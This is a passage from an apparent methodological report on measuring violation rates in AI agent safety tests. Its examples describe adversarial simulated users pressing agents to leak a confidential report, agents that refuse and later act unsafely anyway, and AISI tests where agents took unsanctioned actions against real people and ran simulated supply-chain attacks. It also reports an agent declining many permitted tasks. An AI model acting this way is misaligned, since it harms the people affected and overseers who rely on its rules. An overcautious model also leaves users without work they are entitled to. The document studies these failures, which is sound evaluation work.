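If a model were perfectly repeatable and the grader consistent, every single-turn prompt would have a pᵢ of 0 or 1, and a second run would give the same score. An agent using the same model could still have a pᵢ between 0 and 1 on some scenarios. Suppose the simulated Mei writes "do whatever is cheapest" in 30% of episodes, and the agent issues the return without her confirmation in those episodes and no others. The violation rate for that scenario is 30%, and the variance is 0.21, which comes entirely from the environment.

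A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so single-turn outcomes can vary too. Changes in the environment can also reduce variance. If a slower server makes an approval expire in every episode instead of half of them, an agent that never checks the expiry time goes from a 50% violation rate to 100%, and its outcomes no longer vary between episodes.

### Sample size, base rate and divergence

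In this table, each row after the top one changes one feature of the test:

| Test | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 2% unsafe on average (10 always unsafe, 20 unsafe half the time) | 0.22 points |
| 1,000 prompts, each with a 2% chance | 0.44 points |
| 50 scenarios, each with a 2% chance | 2.0 points |
| 50 scenarios, each with a 25% chance | 6.1 points |

Spreading the violations evenly doubles the standard deviation. Cutting the number of tasks from 1,000 to 50 multiplies the standard deviation by 4.5, and raising the violation rate from 2% to 25% multiplies it by 3.1.

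The standard deviation of the score can't exceed 0.44 percentage points for 1,000 prompts with an average violation rate of 2%, or 6.1 points for 50 scenarios with an average rate of 25%. Both limits assume that every prompt or scenario in the set has the same chance of a violation. The second limit is 14 times the first entirely because of the differences in sample size and base rate, so the ratio doesn't show that agents behave more erratically.

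The two scores are about equally noisy relative to their rates, since 0.44 points is 22% of a 2% rate and 6.1 points is 24% of a 25% rate. To tell whether the violation rate has doubled, an evaluator should look mainly at the expected number of violations, which is 20 in the large test and 12.5 in the small one.

### BLINDSPOT

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) tested 13 models as office agents against a simulated user who often tries to make them break a policy. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks the agent to find and summarise a confidential report, which the policy allows. A few turns later, the analyst may ask the agent to send the report to an outside consultant, claiming that management has approved this, although the records contain no valid approval. If the agent refuses, the analyst tries a different justification.

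The benchmark has 35 scenarios in seven domains and 22 kinds of attack. Asif and colleagues pair an attack with a scenario only where the combination makes sense, and call each pair a configuration. For example, an attack that reuses an expired approval needs a scenario with approvals. Episodes average 14.7 turns and can end in five ways: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, unnecessary refusal, or no clear outcome because a tool or the environment failed.

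A program checks the tool calls and the final state of the environment to decide the outcome. Language-model judges handle questions that these checks can't settle, and people review the doubtful cases. An agent that writes a cautious message but shares the file anyway therefore counts as having completed an unsafe action. When the researchers judged episodes by the final response alone, they missed 22% of the unsafe completions that the full procedure found.

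Unsafe completion rates ranged from 2% to 58%. Seven of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Unsafe, one turn | Unsafe, full episode | Unsafe, text only | Initial refusals that later turned unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 12% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 15% | 27% |
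| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 58% | 44% | 60% |

The "text only" version keeps the conversation and the policies, but the agent's actions don't change the environment for later turns. Restoring persistent state raised every model's unsafe completion rate by 1 to 14 points. With persistent state, an earlier action or a change in authorisation can make a later step unsafe.

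A higher rate doesn't always allow more run-to-run variation. For GPT-4o, persistent state raised the largest possible average variance per episode from 0.13 to 0.17. For Mistral Large 3, that maximum stayed at about 0.24 because the two rates, 44% and 58%, are almost equally far from 50%.

An agent can also have a low unsafe rate because it is too cautious. Asif and colleagues gave the agents permitted versions of the same tasks, such as sharing the report with an authorised colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% of them, compared with 98% for Llama-3.3-70B.

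The unsafe rate also depends on whether the simulated user can adapt to the agent. When the user couldn't see the agent's previous response, the rate fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An adaptive user also makes episodes diverge, because its next request depends on how the agent refused the last one.

### When a refusal doesn't last

GPT-4o first refused in 57% of the adversarial episodes, but in 27% of those it later took an unsafe action. A test that stopped at the refusal would count every episode that began with one as safe.

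However, the refusal figures reported by Asif and colleagues are inconsistent. In their results, GPT-5.6 Sol refused and later completed an unsafe action in 4% of adversarial episodes, but its overall unsafe rate is only 2%. The same contradiction appears for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6. Either the two tables cover different sets of episodes or one contains an error, so the refusal rates are best treated as approximate.

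Refusals can also fail without an adaptive attacker. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the patient database several times and tried to run code to delete the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar sequences in several models, including GPT-4o, at temperature 0.

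The study has only four tasks, and its automatic score counts any tool call on a malicious request as misbehaviour, even if the agent only reads a file. The example still shows that a grader needs to check what the agent does after it refuses.

### Fail@k

Asif and colleagues also repeated each configuration and reported Fail@k, the share of configurations with at least one unsafe completion in k episodes. They emphasise that Fail@k increased with k for every model, though it could not have decreased, because extra episodes can't remove a failure that has already occurred. The increase also naturally slows as k grows, because fewer configurations are left that haven't failed.

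It's more useful to compare Fail@k with 1 − (1 − p)^k, the value it would have if every configuration had the same chance p of failing:

| Model | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@10 if failures were evenly spread | Average failures in 10 episodes, among configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 26% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 18% | 40% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 22% | 57% | 3.6 |
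| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% | 93% | 4.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 87% | over 99% | 6.8 |

The last column is 10 times Fail@1 divided by Fail@10. For GPT-5.6 Sol, running 100 configurations for ten episodes each would produce about 30 failures, all in 11 of them, an average of 2.7 per failing configuration.

Failures are therefore concentrated, with most of GPT-5.6 Sol's configurations staying safe in all ten episodes. But the configurations that fail don't fail in every episode. If they did, Fail@10 would equal Fail@1 and the last column would be 10. A single run of the benchmark would probably miss most of GPT-5.6 Sol's vulnerable configurations.

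For all 13 models, Fail@1 is exactly one percentage point higher than the unsafe completion rate. The two measures can differ because they weight episodes differently, but ordinary sampling would make the gap vary between models and sometimes be negative. The researchers don't explain this constant offset. It matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a rate of 2% instead of 3%, evenly spread failures would give a Fail@10 of 18%, closer to the reported 11% but still higher.

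Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't give confidence intervals or the number of configurations, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Readers can't infer the sample size from the dataset of more than 2,500 trajectories, because the reported rates seem to come from a different set of episodes. Over 500 trajectories in the dataset, about a fifth, have no clear outcome, but in the results no model had more than 5% without one.

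### Comparing one turn with a full episode

A direct test of whether multi-step safety results vary more would repeat the same scenarios many times with the same models, at one turn and at full length, and compare the average p(1 − p). BLINDSPOT reports violation rates for both lengths but repeated episodes only for the full length. The difference in variance across repeats therefore has to be inferred, though the published figures constrain it quite well.

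Since Fail@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over configurations,

Fail@3 − Fail@1 = average of p(1 − p)(2 − p)

Because (2 − p) lies between 1 and 2, the average p(1 − p) for a full episode is at least half the difference between Fail@3 and Fail@1, and at most the whole difference. For GPT-4o, Fail@3 is 35% and Fail@1 is 23%, a difference of 0.12, so the average variance is between 0.06 and 0.12. At one turn, its unsafe rate is 5%, so the average variance is at most 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

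For an imagined test with 100 configurations, these limits give the following run-to-run standard deviations:

| Model | One turn | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | at most 1.0 points | 1.9 to 2.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 1.4 points | 2.1 to 3.0 points |
| GPT-4o | at most 2.2 points | 2.4 to 3.5 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | at most 3.8 points | 2.7 to 3.9 points |

In nine of the 13 models, the smallest possible variance for full episodes exceeds the largest possible variance for single turns, though for two of the nine, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, the margin is small enough that it could be sampling error. For the four models with the highest unsafe rates, the ranges overlap, so the figures don't show whether full episodes or single turns vary more.

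This is fairly good evidence that the full-length results vary more, at least for models with low or moderate unsafe rates. It doesn't show that divergence is the reason, because the average violation rate also rises with length, and that alone could account for the extra variation.

The one-turn version also differs from the beginning of a long episode because the simulated user is told the maximum number of turns and may make its unsafe request earlier when it has fewer. This could explain why none of the 16 unsafe trajectories the researchers plotted had failed by turn 4, even though half of GPT-4o's failures also occurred with a four-turn limit. Both versions use the same office tasks, whereas most single-turn safety tests use lists of harmful questions.

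### Intermittent behaviour in AISI's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of these episodes. The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, so it is 10 out of 122 (8%), not 19 out of 122 (16%).

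The rate differed greatly between models. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 episodes (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 episodes between them, an average of about nine each. A model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have a 12% chance of taking no such actions in nine episodes.

An ordinary confidence interval isn't appropriate for the 8% figure, because the episodes weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so one violation could make another more likely. In some episodes, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI says that these conditions were very specific and that it can't yet estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

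In September, AISI described a separate evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the rates were 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). At these rates, a single episode with either model will probably contain no unsanctioned attack.

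GPT-5.6 Sol has very different violation rates in other tests:

| Test | What counts as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| AISI's September simulations | Completing an attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% |
| AISI's July challenge | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% |

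The 48% comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and the 12.6% from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The definitions and tasks differ, so the four figures can't be averaged into one violation rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of test matters more here for judging its safety than a few points of variation between runs.

### What zero violations mean

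If an agent has a 6.3% violation rate, an evaluator who runs ten independent episodes has a 52% chance (0.937¹⁰) of seeing no violations. At Astra's 29.2% rate, that chance is 3%. The evaluator needs 47 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation at the 6.3% rate.

This calculation also works in reverse. After n clean episodes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

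| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An agent can complete a safety test without a violation even if its true violation rate is above zero. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. If a company then used it for 100,000 similar episodes, it would break the rule in about 1,000 of them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average partly because failures this rare would hardly change the average.

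If the 300 clean episodes consist of six in each of 50 scenarios, the average violation rate across those scenarios is probably below 1%. This limit holds even if some scenarios are riskier than others, because uneven rates make a clean test less likely for the same average. But the six episodes from any one scenario show only that its violation rate is probably below 39%, so an agent could have a serious problem in one scenario and still pass.

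The table also applies only if the episodes are independent. If all 300 share the same tool order and fault schedule, a clean result is much weaker evidence about other conditions. In the AISI challenge, an agent's behaviour could depend on what earlier agents had left behind, so the evaluator would need to reset that shared state before applying the formula.

The grader may also miss violations. If it detects only 78%, as in BLINDSPOT's test of judging by the final response, the limit after 300 apparently clean episodes rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. This correction assumes that the grader misses violations at random. If it never detects a particular kind of violation, running more episodes won't show how often that kind occurs. AISI manually reviews transcripts to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results, but even careful reviewers can overlook something.

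An agent can commit no violations in one set of scenarios and many in another. In OpenAI's test, Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulations, Astra had the higher rate, at 29.2% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results would be compatible even if OpenAI's 0% came from 10,000 episodes, because the tests put the agents in different situations.

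OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules across its alignment evaluations as a whole. That may be true of the situations in those evaluations, but in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

If an evaluator observes no violations in 300 independent episodes across 50 scenarios, the average violation rate in those scenarios is probably below 1%. Calling the agent safe would also require evidence that the scenarios include the situations where it is most likely to break the rule.

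## Splitting the variance and choosing the number of episodes

The precision of an estimated violation rate depends on both the number of episodes and how they are divided among tasks and environments. With 800 episodes, an evaluator could run 800 tasks once each or 40 tasks 20 times each. In the second design, each task's 20 episodes could share one frozen environment or each use a new one. These choices can double or triple the standard error.

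### Tasks, environment draws and model samples

Suppose a test has T tasks. For each task, the evaluator draws E versions of the environment, each with its own stock, tool order and fault schedule, and the agent attempts each version M times. An episode scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The score of episode m, in draw e of task t, can be written as

Y_tem = μ + a_t + b_te + c_tem

Here μ is the average violation rate over all tasks of this kind, a_t is task t's own rate minus that average, b_te is the shift caused by the environment draw, and c_tem is the remaining randomness in the episode. The variances of a_t, b_te and c_tem are s_task, s_env and s_model, respectively.

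The test's result is the average of all TEM scores. It contains TE independent environment shifts, and averaging them divides their variance by TE. It contains TEM independent model terms, which average out faster. If the evaluator repeats the test on the same tasks, the a_t stay the same and add no variation, so

Var(average, fixed tasks) = s_env/(TE) + s_model/(TEM)

If the result is meant to hold for new tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks is also random and adds s_task/T to the variance.

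*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. A safety report should therefore state which of the two accuracies its interval describes.

The label s_model is slightly misleading, because the term includes variation from everything the evaluator can't hold fixed. For example, a simulated user that runs on a hosted model will word its replies differently even when the world's seed is the same, and s_model includes that variation.

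### Spending 800 episodes

Suppose s_task is 0.06, s_env is 0.02 and s_model is 0.08. For yes-or-no scores the three parts add up to p̄(1 − p̄), so a total of 0.16 corresponds to a violation rate of 20%. With 40 tasks and 20 episodes per task, the standard deviation of the measured rate depends on how the evaluator divides the 20 episodes:

| Episodes per task | These 40 tasks | New tasks of the same kind |
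|---|---|---|
| 1 frozen draw, sampled 20 times | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 4 draws, sampled 5 times each | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 fresh draws, sampled once each | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |

With frozen draws, the variance on the same tasks is 0.02/40 + 0.08/800, or 0.0006. With fresh draws, it is 0.02/800 + 0.08/800, or 0.000125. About 170 episodes with fresh draws would be as precise as the 800 with frozen draws. Running more episodes on the frozen draws hardly helps, because the first term alone leaves a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

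An evaluator who works only with the frozen draws can't see this problem. Repeated runs differ only because of the model, so the evaluator would estimate a standard error of √(0.08/800), or 1.0 point, when the real one is 2.4 points.

For new tasks, the choice of tasks causes most of the uncertainty, and fresh draws reduce the standard deviation only from 4.6 to 4.0 points. Using more tasks reduces it much further. With fresh draws throughout, the standard deviation is 2.1 points for 200 tasks with four episodes each and 1.4 points for 800 tasks with one episode each.

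In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) also recommend using as many tasks as possible before repeating any. They calculate that if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks with four episodes each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks with 40 episodes each. They call that ratio typical, but their own measurements imply ratios between 0.4 and 3.4. At those ratios the standard error is still 61% to 67% smaller, so the advice holds.

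One reason to sample a draw more than once is cost. If preparing an environment costs c_env and running an episode in it costs c_ep, the most precise design for a given budget on fixed tasks has

M = √[(s_model × c_env) / (s_env × c_ep)]

In the example, s_model is four times s_env, so M is 2 if preparing a draw costs as much as running an episode. If a person has to check each generated website, which costs as much as nine episodes, M rises to 6. When the evaluator can create a new world from a seed at almost no cost, one sample per draw is best.

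### Estimating the parts from disagreements

The other reason to repeat draws is to measure s_env and s_model separately. For yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator can do this by counting how often two episodes end differently. The squared difference between two scores is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, and on average it equals twice the variance of whatever differs between the episodes. In the example, the expected results are:

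| Pairs of episodes | Share with different outcomes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same draw | 16% | 2 × s_model |
| Same task, different draws | 20% | 2 × (s_env + s_model) |
| Different tasks | 32% | 2 × (s_task + s_env + s_model) |

Half of 16% gives s_model = 0.08. Half the gap between 20% and 16% gives s_env = 0.02, and half the gap between 32% and 20% gives s_task = 0.06. In a small pilot, one of these gaps can come out negative by chance. The evaluator can then treat that part as zero, though its true value may not be zero.

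This is a form of the method of moments, which sets observed averages equal to the values a statistical model predicts and solves for the unknowns. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the method to tables of AI models and questions and explains why repeats are necessary. If a model answers each question only once, nobody can tell whether it is unusually weak on that question or was unlucky. Similarly, an evaluator with one episode per draw can't separate the environment's share of the variance from the model's. A pilot with 40 tasks, two draws per task and two episodes per draw takes 160 episodes and provides all three kinds of pair.

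Evaluators can report a valid standard error without estimating s_env and s_model separately. If every episode has a fresh environment draw, pairs of episodes on the same task give the sum s_env + s_model, which is all the formula requires. Separate estimates matter when planning the next test, because they show how much precision evaluators would lose by freezing the environment.

A mixed model, a more elaborate alternative, estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend such models partly because they split the variance. In one example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic questions. Their results were more consistent on any one table question than on any one logic question, but the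 table questions differed more from one another. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they need more assumptions, which the evaluator has to check.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = s_task / (s_task + s_within)

Here s_within is s_env + s_model. In the example, the ICC is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. The ICC is also the correlation between two episodes of the same task with separate environment draws. If the two episodes also share an environment draw, their correlation is 0.08/0.16, or 0.5.

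Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC of question-answering agents by running most of them 64 times on each question. They used all 165 validation questions of GAIA and 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which tests whether agents can find and combine facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. Following a convention from medical research, they call reliability poor when the ICC is below 0.5 and good when it is at least 0.75.

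They interpret a higher ICC as more consistent behaviour, but this can be wrong. Their figures also give s_within, and doubling it gives the chance that two attempts at the same question have different outcomes. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, the GAIA results are:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | ICC | Two attempts differ | GPT-5: accuracy | ICC | Two attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
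| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5 has twice GPT-4o's ICC, but two attempts by GPT-5 at the same question disagree about twice as often as two by GPT-4o. The researchers describe the higher ICC as a dramatic improvement in consistency. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it gets almost every hard question wrong, so its success rate varies little between questions, even though its outcomes rarely change between attempts. The same problem can affect safety results. An agent with a 1% violation rate on every task behaves almost identically everywhere, but its ICC is zero, which the convention labels poor reliability.

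Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. On FRAMES, accuracy rose from 64% with GPT-4o to 77% with GPT-5, while the ICC fell from 0.74 to 0.50. With 64 attempts per question, that gain of nearly 14 points is about 20 standard errors on the 50 questions tested. Whether it extends to new questions depends on how much the gain varies from question to question, which the two ICCs don't measure.

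Their ICC estimates fell as they added attempts, from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions. They conclude that complex tasks need at least 32 attempts. Most of this decline comes from how they estimated the variance between questions. They used the variance of the observed question averages, which with n attempts per question is too large by s_within/n on average. Applying this bias to their 64-attempt results for GPT-5 predicts an ICC of 0.69 with two attempts and 0.66 with four, exactly the values they measured. Subtracting s_within/n removes the bias, and the pair method does so automatically. Far fewer than 32 attempts may then be enough, especially if there are many tasks.

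The within-question variance in this study combines variation from the model, the web searches and the language-model grader. It also includes the effect of timeouts, because attempts longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. The ICC therefore doesn't show how much of the inconsistency came from the environment.

### Causes that all tasks share

The formula for the variance of the average assumes that each task gets its own environment draws. But some causes affect every task at once, such as the choice of user model or an API performing poorly on a given day. If the evaluator tests on D days, and the day shifts the overall violation rate with variance s_day, the variance of the average increases by s_day/D, regardless of the number of tasks.

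Suppose the day shifts the violation rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, so s_day is 0.0004. With the other parts as before, a fresh draw for every episode and the tasks held fixed, the results are:

| Test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 800 episodes, one day | 2.3 points |
| 80 tasks, 1,600 episodes, one day | 2.2 points |
| 40 tasks, 800 episodes, spread over five days | 1.4 points |
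| 40 tasks, 800 episodes, spread over ten days | 1.3 points |

Doubling the size of the test barely reduces the standard deviation, while spreading the same episodes over five days cuts it by more than a third. Each task should have episodes on every day, since otherwise a bad day could be mistaken for a group of difficult tasks. The same reasoning applies to the variation of nearly 4 points between user models.

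Stanford AIMS Lab gives the corresponding formula for models that answer n_i questions and are scored by n_r raters:

error variance = σ²_pi/n_i + σ²_pr/n_r + σ²_pir,e/(n_i × n_r)

The first term comes from models being unusually strong or weak on particular questions, and the second from raters favouring particular models. The third is the remaining noise. Adding questions shrinks the first and third terms, but only adding raters shrinks the second.

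This formula is for comparing models, so it leaves out a rater's general strictness, which affects all models equally. Similarly, the effect of a bad day largely cancels out of a comparison if the evaluator tests both agents that day, leaving only any extra harm to one of them. If one agent runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the full difference between the days enters the result, and the evaluator can't detect this error by repeating each agent's test on its own day.

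### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each complete n runs of the same benchmark, and the run-to-run standard deviation is σ. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because the measured difference will sometimes fall below the true one. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

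n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many runs each agent needs on their 500 coding tasks. The columns cover the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they measured:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

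Each run is 500 episodes. At the median standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs per agent, or 4,500 episodes. Raising that chance to 95% requires 15 runs, or 7,500 episodes. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference requires 18,000 episodes per agent.

The run counts don't carry over to smaller benchmarks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to a variance of about 0.11 within each task. With 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 88 runs. Those runs total about 4,400 episodes, roughly as many as nine runs of the 500-task benchmark, whereas nine runs of the smaller benchmark would provide only 450.

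The formula also treats σ as known. If the evaluator estimates σ from the same nine runs, each agent needs about one more run. An entry of one run is usable only if σ comes from an earlier experiment, because variability can't be estimated from a single run.

Bjarnason and colleagues checked whether scores roughly followed a normal distribution, and 11 of their 12 groups of runs passed. With 12 tests at the 5% level, at least one would fail by chance almost half the time, so the single failure is not concerning. For rare violations, an exact test for counts is safer than a normal approximation unless there are many runs. At a 2% violation rate, for example, a run of 50 episodes usually contains zero, one or two violations.

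Because σ comes from repeating the same 500 tasks, these calculations apply only to those tasks. If the true gap between two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate of their average gap on new tasks still has a standard error of 0.9 points, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the original 500.

### Before and after safety training

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether safety training has reduced an agent's violation rate from 8% to 4%. If all episodes are independent, the number needed for each version of the model is

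n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This is 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0384)/0.0016, or about 550 episodes per model. With only 50 episodes per model, the developer would expect four violations before training and two after, a difference far too small to tell the versions apart.

Few safety tests have 550 different tasks, so developers usually repeat the ones they have. Repeated episodes of one task form a *cluster*, which makes the estimate less precise in the same way as sharing an environment draw does. With m episodes per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many episodes as it would if they were all independent. Ten episodes per task and a correlation of 0.3 give a factor of 3.7. If the two model versions attempt different tasks and the result is meant to apply to new ones, the developer needs about 2,000 episodes per version, spread over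 roughly 200 tasks.

Ignoring clusters can make an interval far too narrow. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that treats every attempt as independent. For GPT-5 on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, this would give a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. They report an interval of ±16 points, which is appropriate for generalizing to new questions because it treats the 26 questions as the sample. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four ways of calculating uncertainty on question-answering tests and an agent benchmark, and also finds that methods that ignore this structure give biased estimates.

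Pairing recovers much of the loss. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the developer can subtract their violation rates task by task, and difficulty that affects both versions cancels out. The variance of the difference on one task is

s_task,1 + s_task,2 − 2r√(s_task,1 × s_task,2) + (s_within,1 + s_within,2)/m

where r is the correlation between the two versions' true violation rates across tasks. With ρ = 0.3, the task variances are 0.0221 before training and 0.0115 after, and the within-task variances add up to 0.0784. If r is 0.8, the variance is 0.0336 − 0.0255 + 0.0078, or 0.0159. The developer then needs 7.84 × 0.0159/0.0016, or about 78 tasks.

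| Design | Episodes per model |
|---|---|
| One episode per task, different tasks for each version | 550 |
| Ten per task, different tasks for each version | 2,000 |
| Ten per task, same tasks, r = 0.5 | 1,250 |
| Ten per task, same tasks, r = 0.8 | 780 |
| Ten per task, same tasks, r = 0.9 | 620 |
| Same tasks, result applies only to those tasks | 380 |

The value of r depends on what the training changed. If it made the agent somewhat more careful everywhere, the same tasks will remain the riskiest and r will be high. If it eliminated one kind of violation and left another untouched, r will be lower. The developer can estimate r from a pilot, but has to correct for noise in the task rates, which makes the observed correlation too low. Giving both versions the same environment draws can further reduce the number of episodes needed.

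If tasks are plentiful, one episode per version on each of about 420 shared tasks would be enough at r = 0.8, compared with 780 episodes when each task has ten. Repeating tasks helps mainly when there are no more to add.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and repetition can achieve together. HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, has only 164 problems. For typical pairs of models that solve about half of them, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be significant:

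| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging several answers per problem reduces the randomness of individual answers but not the variation in difficulty between problems. Pairing cancels most of that variation, so the randomness that averaging can reduce becomes the larger source of noise. Wang finds this pattern across many benchmarks. The figures come mostly from comparisons of task success, so a safety evaluator should check whether two agents tend to break rules on the same tasks before counting on a similar gain.

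### An interval for the choice of tasks

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents in July 2026 on 328 cases built from 76 ordinary office tasks. In each case, a document, web page, tool or other source contained malicious instructions. Each of the 20 combinations of five models and four scaffolds attempted every case once, for 6,560 episodes.

The agents behaved unsafely in 68% of all episodes. The researchers also report a rate of 75.75% (95% interval 72.1% to 79.5%), which excludes inconclusive episodes and most of the safe episodes without confirmed contact with the malicious instructions. To calculate the interval, they drew 76 tasks at random from the original 76, allowing repeats, and included every episode from each drawn task. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

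Drawing whole tasks accounts for the clustering of episodes within tasks. If the 5,889 episodes behind the rate were independent, the interval would extend only 1.1 points either side instead of 3.7. They estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 510 independent episodes would. How the researchers weight the tasks matters just as much, since giving each of the 76 tasks equal weight lowers the rate to 72.0%.

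Zhou and colleagues state that the interval reflects the choice of source tasks and not variation across repeated executions. Chance in individual episodes still widens the interval somewhat by adding scatter to the task averages. But each combination attempted each case only once, so nobody can tell how much of the width comes from that chance, or how far a combination's rate would move if it attempted the same 328 cases again. The interval also leaves out anything that affected all the tasks during those two weeks, such as a temporary change to a hosted model.

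The missing repeats matter most for small differences between combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers report that no scaffold was safest with all five models. OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate with three models and Hermes with the other two. However, Hermes's lead over OpenClaw was only 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second attempt at the same cases could easily reverse both results and leave OpenClaw safest with every model. The 8-point gap between the two scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much harder to explain by chance. It would be about three standard errors even if every case had the same risk, which would make repeated results as variable as possible.

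Repeating only some of the cases would be enough to measure the missing variation. Running each combination once more on a random 100 of the 328 cases, on a different day, would take 2,000 extra episodes. Half the share of cases whose outcome changed would estimate the variance within cases, including any effect of the day.

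## Broken episodes and what a report must state

An episode can end without showing how the agent would have behaved. The agent may run out of time, its machine may crash, a website may block it, or the simulated user may leave halfway through the conversation. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the episode.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 episodes. Ten of them break, and the agent violates a rule in 9 of the other 90. There are four ways to treat the broken ones:

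| Treatment | Violation rate | Assumption about the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed tasks with no violation | 9% | None would have contained a violation |
| Drop them | 10% | They would have contained violations as often as the rest |
| Rerun each one until it finishes | About 10% | The same as for dropping |
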